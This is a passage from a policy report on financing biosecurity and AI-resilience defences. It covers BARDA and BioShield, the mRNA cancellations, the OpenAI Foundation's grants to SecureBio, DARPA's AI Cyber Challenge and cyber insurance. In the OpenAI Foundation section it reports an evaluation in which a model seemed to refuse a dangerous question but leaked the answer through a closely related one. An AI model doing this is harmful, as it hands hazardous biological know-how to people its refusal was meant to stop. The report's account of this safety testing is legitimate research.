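In the last column, with no push funding, a government that keeps its word pays an average of $714 million per attempt instead of $500 million. The funding cycle therefore makes pull funding more expensive even for a government that intends to pay.

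The $2 billion figure leaves out the cost of waiting. If investors want a 10% yearly return and the prize arrives eight years after they spend the money, they need about $4.3 billion. But companies usually learn something before they spend the whole budget, which reduces the prize they need. If a $100 million trial eliminates half the projects, and half of the rest succeed after another $400 million, the average attempt costs $300 million and the prize falls from $2 billion to $1.2 billion.

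### BioShield, BARDA and the stockpile

Project BioShield began in 2004 as pull funding. Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy countermeasures. That year the government ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small company, for $877.5 million, payable on delivery. VaxGen struggled to complete development, and the government cancelled the order in 2006. Taxpayers didn't have to pay for the undelivered doses, but the country still had no new vaccine.

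Congress created BARDA the same year, which added push funding. BARDA can pay for trials and manufacturing work before there is a product, and BioShield can then buy what succeeds. ASPR calls these purchases a "market guarantee". The combination resembles the middle row of the table, where a company needs a smaller prize because it has less of its own money at risk.

The government used both methods for COVID-19 vaccines. It agreed to give Moderna up to $955 million for development and later ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no federal money for development but received a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer could afford that risk, but many small companies couldn't.

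*The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reported in 2014 that BARDA had signed purchase contracts worth more than $2 billion and that BioShield had added 11 products to the stockpile, though observers still disagreed about its success. Since 2007 BARDA has invested in 39 products through BioShield, and companies have delivered 27 of them to the stockpile or hold them ready for the government. By March 2026, BARDA-supported products had received 110 approvals or clearances from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), up from 86 in January 2024. Emergency money paid for part of this, so the totals don't show what the regular budget can achieve alone.

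But drugs and vaccines expire, and once BARDA has bought the first supplies, the stockpile's budget has to cover replacements. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that the yearly cost of replenishing 13 such products, including smallpox and Ebola vaccines, would rise from $126 million in 2025 to $947 million in 2029. The stockpile's entire 2026 budget is $1 billion, which also has to cover warehouses, antibiotics, antivirals and chemical antidotes. Elsewhere, ASPR gives a much lower total for moving products into the stockpile and replenishing them, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

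If the stockpile can't buy a product that has no other customers, the manufacturer may stop making it. ASPR warns that the government could then lose both the product and the money it spent on development. It would have paid for the research (push) without providing the market that made it worthwhile (pull). A stockpile contract therefore keeps a production line open as well as buying doses.

An advance market commitment is another form of pull funding. Donors promise to top up the price of a vaccine if it meets a set standard and countries want to use it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Companies had already nearly finished suitable vaccines, so the money probably did more to expand production than to prompt new research. Payment per dose worked because children catch the disease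 every year. For a vaccine against a disease that may never appear, the funder would have to buy a reserve or pay the company a yearly fee to stay ready.

BARDA has also started a prize for antiviral drugs. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a competition worth up to $150 million for drugs that each work against several related viruses. In August nine teams won $2.5 million each to fund their next studies, and the next stage offers up to $52.5 million for reaching milestones. Most of this money works like push funding, because teams receive it long before they have a finished drug. The full $150 million is far below the $2 billion in the example, so a successful team will need another funder or paying patients. Some of the target viruses, such as dengue, infect people every year, so drugs for them could have paying patients.

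### A lapsed law and an unfunded plan

ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) explains that the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 brought many post-2001 reforms into one framework. The law needs periodic renewal, and its core authorities expired in 2023. Citeline's *US FDA Gets Wanted Pathogen Program, Manufacturers Get Longer BARDA Contracts* describes competing House and Senate bills approved in committee that July. In December 2024, congressional leaders included a renewal in a spending bill, then dropped it when they cut the bill down.

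On 24 November 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced another renewal bill. The lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies and suppliers of countermeasures, according to *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). But it doesn't seem to have stopped funding. ASPR lists the legal authority for BARDA's research and BioShield as indefinite, and Congress increased both budgets in 2026. The lapse is more likely to harm planning, since a company considering a ten-year project may wonder how committed its main customer is.

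The bigger failure was that Congress did not fund the Biden administration's plans to apply the lessons of COVID-19, although it was still paying for the response to COVID-19 itself. In September 2021 the administration proposed $65.3 billion over seven to ten years for faster vaccines, better treatments, early warning and other defences. In 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five years.

ASPR's July 2026 budget plan similarly estimates that four health agencies need $66.9 billion for the 2025 to 2029 fiscal years, which is $33.5 billion more than they would get if funding stayed at the level the president proposed for 2026. Congress gave ASPR more than the president proposed for that year. Holding funding for BARDA, BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile at the enacted level would shrink the gap by about $2 billion.

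An agency that estimates its own needs "without regard to competing priorities" will usually arrive at a large number. BARDA's share, which includes BioShield and pandemic influenza, would rise from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion in a single year, and BARDA probably couldn't spend that much well so quickly. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP, a news service on infectious disease, that the document doesn't set out a cohesive plan of action (*Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*). The law requires an updated plan every March, but the previous one came out in March 2024.

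### The mRNA terminations

On 5 August 2025 HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its work on mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of a virus. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, equal to about half of BARDA's research budget for the year.

HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from several others and turned down proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. It let some late-stage projects finish. The $500 million includes proposals that had never become contracts, so it should not be read as money saved. The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reports that HHS had made a larger cut in May, when it revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine.

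Officials have given two main reasons. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He promised to move the money to safer vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutate. In February 2026 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, said the government believed in the technology, but that companies had made more than $50 billion from mRNA vaccines and "can fund their own research".

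Scientists objected. Paul Offit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia called the decision "just wrong" and the vaccines "remarkably safe and effective", according to AJMC. Jerome Adams, surgeon general during President Trump's first term, predicted that the move would "cost lives", according to BioPharm International (2025). Bill Moss of the International Vaccine Access Center said that developers can adapt mRNA vaccines very quickly when a virus changes.

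Kennedy was right that protection against COVID-19 infection weakened as the virus mutated, but protection against severe illness lasted much better, and keeping people out of hospital is a pandemic vaccine's main purpose. mRNA vaccines can also be developed faster, because developers can start as soon as they have a virus's genetic sequence, while the whole-virus vaccines that HHS prefers require growing the virus in bulk. If a month's delay added 1% to the damage from a $10 trillion pandemic, it would cost $100 billion, or 200 times the value of the terminated projects. The claim about flu also looks weaker after a federal vaccine panel backed Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine in June 2026 (CIDRAP's *Moderna’s mRNA flu vaccine gets thumbs up from federal vaccine panel*).

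Makary is right that a company with billions of dollars from earlier vaccines can afford a trial, and subsidies for work it would do anyway are wasted. But past profits don't give a company a reason to develop a vaccine that may have no buyer.

Moderna's bird flu vaccine trial went ahead without US money, as Makary might have expected, but it needed another subsidy. HealthDay's *Moderna Starts Large Bird Flu Study Despite Earlier HHS Funding Loss* (2026) reports that the trial began in April 2026 with about 4,000 adults, after the cut delayed it. Moderna had secured up to $54.3 million from CEPI, an international vaccine funder. The cancelled contract had covered more than this trial and had given the US government the right to buy doses.

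That August, BARDA also partly terminated a trial of Vaxart's COVID-19 vaccine pill, which doesn't use mRNA. Vaxart (2026) puts the drop in enrolment at about 50%, but available funding fell by only about 25%, from about $461 million to $345 million. The cost per participant therefore rose by about half. Much of a trial's cost doesn't depend on how many people enrol, so stopping halfway wastes part of what the government has already spent.

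### Wastewater monitoring

People infected with any of many common viruses shed fragments of the virus into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. One sample from a treatment plant can cover tens of thousands of people, including those who never get tested. The CDC set up a national wastewater monitoring system in September 2020, and emergency COVID-19 money paid for much of its growth. Local laboratories that relied on this money had no guarantee of regular funding after it ran out.

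For the 2026 fiscal year the administration proposed cutting the system's funding from about $125 million to $25 million. Congress can reject such proposals, as it did that year with the administration's cuts to BARDA and the stockpile. But even an unsuccessful proposal can make a city reluctant to sign a long laboratory contract. Gaps in sampling also weaken later monitoring, because analysts need earlier readings to recognise an unusual one and sites can't go back and collect the samples they missed.

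The $100 million saving would be about 30 cents per American. The value of monitoring, though, depends on somebody having the authority, staff and supplies to act when it detects an outbreak.

### What standing readiness is worth

Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a pandemic that causes $10 trillion in losses. The average loss is then $300 billion a year. If better preparation would reduce the damage by 5%, it is worth $15 billion a year:

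value of readiness = yearly chance × loss × reduction in damage = 0.03 × $10 trillion × 0.05 = $15 billion

All three inputs are illustrative. The size of the loss is plausible, since the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly half of it in lost output. The chance of another pandemic on that scale and the reduction in damage are much harder to estimate.

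| Yearly chance | Loss | Reduction in damage | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 trillion | 1% | $0.5 billion |
| 3% | $10 trillion | 1% | $3 billion |
| 1% | $10 trillion | 5% | $5 billion |
| 3% | $10 trillion | 5% | $15 billion |
| 3% | $20 trillion | 10% | $60 billion |

The highest value is 120 times the lowest, so the calculation is too imprecise to use for setting a budget. It is more useful for finding how much a programme must reduce the damage to be worth its budget. BARDA research, BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile together receive $3.2 billion in 2026. With a 3% chance of a $10 trillion loss, they are worth the money if they reduce the damage by about 1.1%. The administration wanted to save $100 million a year on wastewater monitoring, but that spending would be worthwhile if it reduced the damage by only one part in 3,000.

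ASPR's larger request is harder to justify. To break even, the extra $33.5 billion over three years, or about $11 billion a year, would have to reduce the damage by a further 3.7%. It might, but the first $3 billion presumably went to some of the best opportunities. If AI made biological attacks easier and raised the yearly chance from 3% to 4%, the extra money would need to reduce the damage by only 2.8%.

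*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* found no quantitative assessment of how US health security spending had changed the chance of a pandemic or an attack. It cites a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. With the same illustrative inputs, that reduction would be worth $60 billion a year. Even if the World Bank overestimated the reduction tenfold, the benefit would exceed the cost.

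This calculation counts everyone's losses, but a government mostly answers to its own voters. If a third of the $10 trillion loss fell on the United States, the $15 billion benefit would be worth only $5 billion to Americans. Elections also encourage cuts, because the savings are immediate and the harm will probably fall in somebody else's term. With a 3% yearly risk, a member of the House who votes to cut preparedness has a 94% chance of completing a two-year term without a pandemic.

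### Keeping the money steady

Longer appropriations are the most direct remedy. BioShield's original $5.6 billion fund showed companies that the government had money to buy their products for a decade. Since that fund ended, BioShield has depended on yearly votes. Congress could again commit money for several years of purchases, ideally including the cost of replacing expired doses.

A weaker version is "no-year" money, which an agency can keep until it needs it. The pandemic influenza programme already receives $280 million of its $308 million this way. No-year money prevents a rush to spend before a deadline, but it doesn't guarantee more funding the next year. Under either version, a later Congress can take back unspent money. Legislators moved some of BioShield's original fund to other programmes.

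Longer-term budgets wouldn't have saved the mRNA projects, because HHS chose to end them while it had the money to continue. Larger cancellation payments would make companies more confident but would also make it more expensive to drop a failing project. One compromise is for the government to owe the full payment only if the company has met its agreed milestones.

A dedicated emergency fund could shorten the wait for money at the start of an outbreak. The CDC has had a small one since 2019, and HHS released about $105 million from it in early 2020, before Congress passed the first COVID-19 law, which provided $8.3 billion. A fund of several billion dollars could have paid for the Zika response during the seven months Congress took to approve money for it. The rules would need to define an emergency tightly enough to keep the fund from covering ordinary budget shortfalls, and refill it automatically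 after each use. A fund that opens only in an emergency can't keep laboratory staff employed between outbreaks, so it has to supplement regular funding.

Factories pose a harder problem because a plant that waits for a pandemic earns nothing and its workers get no practice. In 2012 the government chose a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions as one of its reserve factories for emergencies. When COVID-19 arrived, the plant had to expand and train people in a hurry. Workers contaminated millions of doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in 2021, and the government ended its contract with Emergent that year.

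A flu vaccine factory in Holly Springs, North Carolina, is a better model. The government helped pay for it, and it makes seasonal flu vaccine every year, so its staff already know how to run the equipment if they have to switch to a pandemic strain. The government would still have to pay the owner to put government orders first, because an outbreak might start while the plant was filling ordinary orders.

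The same idea works for some drugs. BARDA prefers to find emergency uses for products that hospitals already buy, so that suppliers can hold a reserve and sell the older stock before it expires. This reduces waste, but the reserve can still be expensive. Leukine, which helps cancer patients regain white blood cells, also treats radiation sickness. It is the most expensive item on ASPR's replenishment list, at $605 million over five years. Smallpox vaccine has much less ordinary demand, so the government has to keep buying it for as long as it wants a reserve.

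## Philanthropic and public research funds for defensive technology

Unlike a smallpox vaccine, a new kind of defence often has no reliable buyer, because few governments will order a system that nobody has shown to work. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, is building one such system, which sequences the genetic material in sewage and nasal swabs without targeting particular viruses. Standard tests look for known viruses, so they could miss one that somebody had engineered. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million, mainly to make the system faster.

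Philanthropists and public research agencies can fund defensive technology like this because they don't need a customer and can accept failures. Suppose a funder gives $2 million to each of ten projects, and each has a 10% chance of producing a defence worth $100 million to the public. On average, one project will succeed, so the $20 million produces an expected $100 million in benefits. But there is a 35% chance that all ten fail, which a private donor can accept more easily than an official who has to defend the spending to a legislature.

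Private funders vary in speed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a programme called Fast Grants promised scientists a decision within 48 hours and gave out more than $50 million. By contrast, SecureBio first spoke to one of the people behind its grant in May 2025, more than a year before it could announce the money.

### Grants, prizes and shares

| | Grant | Prize | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the funder pays | Before the work | After a team meets a target | Before the work, in return for shares |
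| Who owns the result | Usually the recipient | Usually the winner | The company, and so its investors |
| Whether others may use it freely | If the grant's terms require it | If the rules require it | Rarely |
| What it suits | Open-ended research and running costs | A goal that judges can measure | A product with paying customers |

A funder can make a tool a public good without owning it, by letting the recipient keep the rights but requiring an open licence. This condition is easier for a university to accept than for a company whose investors expect to profit from exclusive rights.

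### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and AI resilience, its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. It has not published how the money is split between the two. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expected it to invest at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes, which also cover jobs and community groups. Its main announcements in 2026 were as follows.

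| Purpose | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research | $100 million | April |
| Effects of AI on jobs and the economy | $250 million | May |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million, still being finalised | Mid-2026 |
| Access to hepatitis C treatment | $100 million | August |
| Open datasets for medical research | More than $125 million | September |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million | October |

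These add up to at least $755 million, about a sixth of which is for resilience. Only part of that share is for hardening. Zaremba lists four areas of resilience work: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Taylor's earlier list didn't include cybersecurity. If the four areas received equal amounts, the two that involve hardening would together get about $65 million.

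Some of the medical money could indirectly help with outbreaks. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) justifies the dataset grants with the usual argument for public goods. The $100 million for hepatitis C went to the Common Health Coalition and was the foundation's largest gift up to September, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*.

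凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It had given only about $41 million in 2025. The payments cover every programme, not only resilience. The clearest example of what the resilience money buys is SecureBio's $17.2 million, which is about 13% of the $130 million if it came out of that sum.

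SecureBio plans to cut the time between taking a sample and having a usable result from 14 days to three. If cases doubled every four days, a warning 11 days earlier would come when the outbreak was about one-seventh the size. Faster results help only once enough people are infected for the virus to show up in a sample, and only if officials act on the warning.

Most of the extra speed should come from better transport, automation and data processing. SecureBio also wants to run more tests. Its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because of the cost of consumables. A funder can therefore increase monitoring by paying for supplies, without buying new equipment.

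The organisation will also hire outsiders to look for gaps an attacker could exploit. It acknowledges that protecting a whole country would take far more money, and hopes to show governments and other donors what a larger system would cost and achieve.

### Wealth that depends on OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that these holdings made it the country's largest charity by estimated assets.

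American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it has no such minimum. A 5% minimum on $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion a year. The $1 billion in commitments is 0.6% of the $167 billion.

The foundation's wealth can also change by more than its $25 billion commitment in a few weeks. Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after aiming for $1.4 trillion. For a 26% stake, the difference is $39 billion. A rising valuation gives the foundation more to spend as AI becomes more capable, which is roughly when defences need more money. But a disastrous AI-enabled attack could bring lawsuits or strict regulation and sharply lower the share price when the need was greatest. The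 foundation could reduce this risk by selling some shares early and setting aside the cash for defence.

The conflict of interest is harder to remove. The foundation is paying to reduce dangers that OpenAI's products may increase, and it gets richer when those products sell. Its board is almost identical to the company's. Several of its senior staff came from OpenAI, including co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme.

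How much it matters who pays depends on what the grant funds. An air filter works equally well whoever pays for it, but an evaluator of OpenAI's models who hopes for another grant has a reason to be lenient. SecureBio does both kinds of work. Its detection team got the grant, while a separate AI team tests models from OpenAI and other companies, and OpenAI has paid for some of those tests.

SecureBio restricts the grant to detection and says the grant places no limits on what any part of the organisation can publish. The AI team has its own leadership and budget. In April 2026, while the foundation was still considering the grant, the team published a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On several tests, the model had appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then given away the answer by solving a closely related one. The assessment's publication is good evidence that the arrangement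 worked at a sensitive moment, but it doesn't rule out a slow drift towards kinder assessments, which would be difficult for anyone to notice, including the team.

Refusing the foundation's money could also mean giving up a large source of funding. If the foundation spent 1% of its 2025 holding on hardening every year, that would be $1.67 billion, well above BARDA's research budget and more than any other private funder in the field could easily match. It makes sense for detection projects to accept such grants on the terms SecureBio got, and for evaluators of OpenAI's models to seek funding elsewhere or receive the money through an independent body that chooses the recipients.

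### Other biosecurity funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has supported biosecurity for much longer. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving helped pay for the system that the OpenAI Foundation is now trying to speed up. With that support, SecureBio and its partners greatly expanded sewage sequencing, added nasal swabs, and built and tested software for spotting engineered sequences. This work has produced real capabilities, but not yet a warning that stopped an outbreak.

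Many of Open Philanthropy's other grants pay for people and advice. It recommended $6.53 million over three years for the Council on Strategic Risks, which runs biosecurity fellowships and works on policy, and £4 million over three years for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It also recommended $198,000 for a Stanford workshop attended by congressional staff. Such grants cost much less than a vaccine trial and could have a large effect if they change how a government spends its money. They are also very hard to evaluate, because dozens of groups can claim some of the credit when a law passes.

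Some grants fund research directly. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave the University of Utah $427,900 to work on drugs against henipaviruses, a group that includes the often deadly Nipah virus. A grant of that size can produce a promising candidate, but it is a tiny fraction of the cost of bringing a drug to market, so a government or company then has to take over.

Sentinel Bio is another grantmaker that specialises in preventing biological catastrophes. Funders with broader interests occasionally make grants in this field too. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, gave $3.4 million to researchers at the University of Virginia to study whether AI models' scores on biology tests predict what people can do in a laboratory (UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026)). The answer would help other funders decide how much to spend.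 If high scores don't translate into laboratory skill, some of the fear about AI and biological weapons is premature.

The AI Safety Fund pools money from AI companies and philanthropists. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each. One grant funds a California Institute of Technology project to detect harmful proteins designed to imitate known ones. Pooling makes it harder for a single company to reward a friendly recipient, though the companies still share an interest in how the public sees AI.

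### Britain's public funds

Governments can also fund research that may not succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, opened an £8.5 million grant programme in 2024 for research on protecting society as AI spreads. First-round grants were worth up to £200,000, enough for a small team to try an idea but not to run a service. In 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on preventing misaligned AI. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business backed that fund, so public money in this field is sometimes mixed with money from AI companies.

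The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, funds larger, riskier projects and gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose and drop them. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to provide mathematical evidence that an AI system running something like a power grid will stay within safe limits. Nobody has done this for a system that complex. A proof also covers only what the people writing it thought to include, so an attacker might get in through something they left out. The tools could still be useful for ordinary software, where engineers already prove small, critical pieces of code correct.

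### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best example of a prize is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs, so they knew which ones the systems should find. They awarded more points for a working patch than for finding a flaw, which was sensible because repair lags far behind discovery.

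The prizes totalled $29.5 million. Seven small businesses received $1 million each to help them take part, and seven semifinalists won $2 million each in August 2024. Team Atlanta won the final a year later and received $4 million, while Trail of Bits received $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. So $21 million was paid out before the final. Without that early money, the competition would have favoured companies that could afford to work unpaid for two years.

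| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 | 54 |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 | 43 |
| Real, previously unknown flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The finalists also produced patches for 11 of the real flaws. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That figure understates the cost of automated repair because it leaves out the two years of engineering behind each system, and not every task ended in a fix. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of review. Dividing all the prize money by the 54 patches gives about $546,000 each, which is equally misleading because the aim was to produce tools that people could keep using.

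There is much less evidence that maintainers routinely use the finalists' systems than that the systems worked in the final. The rules required finalists to release their systems under open-source licences, and DARPA and a partner agency offered another $1.4 million for getting the technology into important software. But the teams had built their systems for the competition's own cloud set-up, which volunteer maintainers don't have. Trail of Bits made a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

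Prize money stops when the competition ends, but somebody still has to adapt the winning tool for new users and keep it working as AI models change. Split evenly among seven systems, $1.4 million is $200,000 each, enough to pay for little more than one engineer for a year. A funder planning another such competition might do better to offer a smaller first prize and pay for two or three years of maintenance. The general-purpose models released in 2026 have probably overtaken parts of these systems, though the parts that test whether a patch works should stay useful longer.

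### Shares in biodefence companies

The company OpenAI has also invested in biodefence. Late in 2025 it led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that uses AI to design antibody drugs against dangerous pathogens. Red Queen Bio had raised $36 million in total by September 2026, according to Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News*. OpenAI's start-up fund also joined a $30 million investment in Valthos, which is developing software to identify biological threats and help update treatments for them.

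A company can raise far more money by selling equity than from a grant, because investors hope to get their money back. Investors also push the company to make something that works and somebody wants. But the most profitable way to sell a defence may not be the one that protects the most people.

Suppose a company can make an antibody for $100 a dose. It could sell two million doses at $300 each to a government, which would give them away, and make a profit of $400 million. Or it could sell 250,000 doses privately at $2,000 each and make $475 million. Its investors would prefer the private sale, even though it would reach only an eighth as many people.

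A product sold for profit can still serve the public if a government or charity buys it for everyone who needs it. So can a detection tool that a health agency pays for, provided the agency can share the warnings. An investor who cares about access has to secure it before investing, while the company still needs the money. The Gates Foundation does this by requiring companies it invests in to make the resulting products available and affordable in poorer countries. A defensive-technology fund could ask for a maximum price in an emergency, or for the right to license the design to another manufacturer if the company fails or changes direction.

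A biodefence company is quite likely to switch to cancer drugs, because they have a steady market and most biodefence drugs don't. Switching to survive doesn't cheat anyone, but it leaves the people who hoped for a biodefence product without one.

OpenAI would gain very little from owning part of a business that sells protection against the misuse of AI, since $15 million is about 0.001% of OpenAI's value. The investment may seem suspicious, but good publicity is a more plausible motive than profit from selling antibodies, and that wouldn't make the drugs less effective.

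### Defensive acceleration and its critics

Many of these funders share an idea that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out in *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. He argued that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that people should deliberately speed up the second kind. He called this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples included cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software. Buterin has also paid for such work through Balvi, a fund that began with COVID-19 research.

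Buterin's argument is partly about political power. Where attacking is easy, people need a strong authority to protect them, and that authority can turn on them. With good defences of their own, they can be safe without one, so he wants tools that don't rely on a central authority to decide who the good people are.

Companies have adopted the phrase "defensive acceleration" without Buterin's argument for decentralisation. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* uses it for a programme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialised biology model. OpenAI decides who qualifies. There are good reasons to restrict a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, but Buterin's case for d/acc doesn't support this kind of centralised defence.

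One objection to funding defensive technology is that attackers may be able to use it too. A program that finds flaws helps whoever runs it first, and research on a dangerous virus can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The problem is serious for AI models but much less serious for air filters, which are almost useless to an attacker. Funders who take the objection seriously should favour defences like air filters. They should also be willing to keep some results private when the research could help attackers, even though that makes the results less of a public good.

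Others worry that better defences will make AI developers careless. Suppose a new defence cuts the damage from each attack by 20%, but developers relax their safeguards in response and attacks become 25% more common. Total damage is then unchanged, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A response that large seems unlikely for a single detection project, since lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity give companies other reasons to keep their safeguards. The argument is stronger when a company uses its donations to argue against regulation.

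The deepest disagreement is over whether defence can keep up with AI at all. People who expect AI to far surpass human abilities doubt that filters and patches would hold it back for long. Buterin takes this doubt seriously. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he added proposals for legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to temporarily cut the world's available computing power. On that view, defensive technology gives people more time, but they still have to decide how to use that time.

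### When a funder leaves

Small fields can lose most of their funding suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the owners of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, started in February 2022 with pandemics among its priorities. By September it had committed about $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned, and many groups never received the money they had been promised. Some that had been paid faced demands to return the money to FTX's creditors.

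A funder can also withdraw in an orderly way. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of work on nuclear risk, announced that it would stop funding the field. It made final grants to ease the transition, but it was still withdrawing the next year, when Russia invaded Ukraine and interest in nuclear risk was rising.

Biosecurity faces the same danger. Replacing SecureBio's grant would take about five grants the size of Hewlett's, or more than three times the whole AI Safety Fund round. The field also has few people who judge proposals. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's life sciences programme, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. His experience is valuable, but if the same people move between the main funders, a proposal that one funder rejects may struggle at the next.

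In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of the company to a fund for the public good, and its seven founders separately promised 80% of their fortunes to charity. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) puts the combined philanthropic resources of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk at almost $300 billion, but finds no detailed plans for the new funds. A second large funder would give organisations somewhere else to apply, but it would offer less protection against a fall in the value of AI companies, which would hit both funders at once.

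Recipients can protect themselves a little by keeping a year's costs in reserve, and funders can help by promising several years of support and giving early notice of when it will end. SecureBio's plan for the $17.2 million covers one year. If the faster system works, the federal government is the obvious organisation to run it permanently, but the Trump administration has already tried to cut the government's existing wastewater monitoring.

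## What insurers can and cannot pay for

Insurers have a reason to care about security for as long as they sell cyber policies, whereas philanthropists can lose interest. Cyber insurance covers a firm's costs after an attack, such as restoring data, replacing lost income and settling claims from customers. Insurers save money when policyholders avoid attacks, so they could in principle use those savings to pay for hardening.

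### How an insurer can make its customers safer

An insurer first asks applicants about their defences, such as whether employees need a second proof of identity to log in and whether the firm keeps backups that an attacker can't reach. It can then turn away firms without these controls or charge them more. Some insurers also scan customers' systems from outside. Tom Draper of Coalition, an insurance agency that does this, told Dyson (2026) that if attackers are using advanced scanning, insurers need to do the same. After an attack, the insurer can send lawyers and technical specialists, which helps small firms most because they rarely have their own.

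The main drawback of insurance is moral hazard. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* explains that a firm may neglect prevention if it expects its insurer to cover the losses.

Suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of an attack that costs $2 million, and a $30,000 control would halve that chance. Without insurance, the control saves the firm $50,000 on average, so it's worth buying. With full insurance, it saves the firm nothing unless the premium falls. If the firm has to pay the first $500,000 of any loss, the control saves it $12,500, which is too little to justify buying it. But the insurer saves the other $37,500, so it could offer a $20,000 discount on the premium. The firm would then buy the control, and the insurer would still save $17,500.

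The discount works only if the insurer can check that the firm has the control. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy. It alleged that the manufacturer had claimed to use extra login checks widely but had used them only on its firewall.

Insurance can also make other people less safe. Paying a ransom may be the cheapest way to get one customer working again, but it helps to finance later attacks. The *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), from the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, puts insurers' ransom payments in 2025 at $139 million across 2,198 claims, or about $63,000 each.

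### Are insured firms safer?

The evidence that particular controls work is fairly good. Marsh McLennan, whose subsidiary Marsh is a large insurance broker, compared clients' answers about 12 controls with their claims. Recamara reports in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* that firms that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. For the firm in the example, a 13% reduction would be worth $13,000 a year. An earlier Marsh McLennan study, from 2023, linked patching serious flaws within seven days to a 50% lower chance of an incident, and thorough use of extra login checks to a nearly 30% lower chance.

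Neither study was an experiment, and firms that rehearse or patch quickly probably also have better staff and bigger budgets, which could explain part of the apparent benefit. But firms often buy controls after a break-in, which makes the controls look less effective than they are. Survey data from Israeli firms, corrected for this second bias, suggest that controls do reduce break-ins.

It is much less clear that insurance gets firms to adopt these controls. Coalition said in 2024 that its policyholders made 64% fewer claims than the market average. But Coalition chooses its customers, and firms that agree to an insurer's scans may already be more careful than others.

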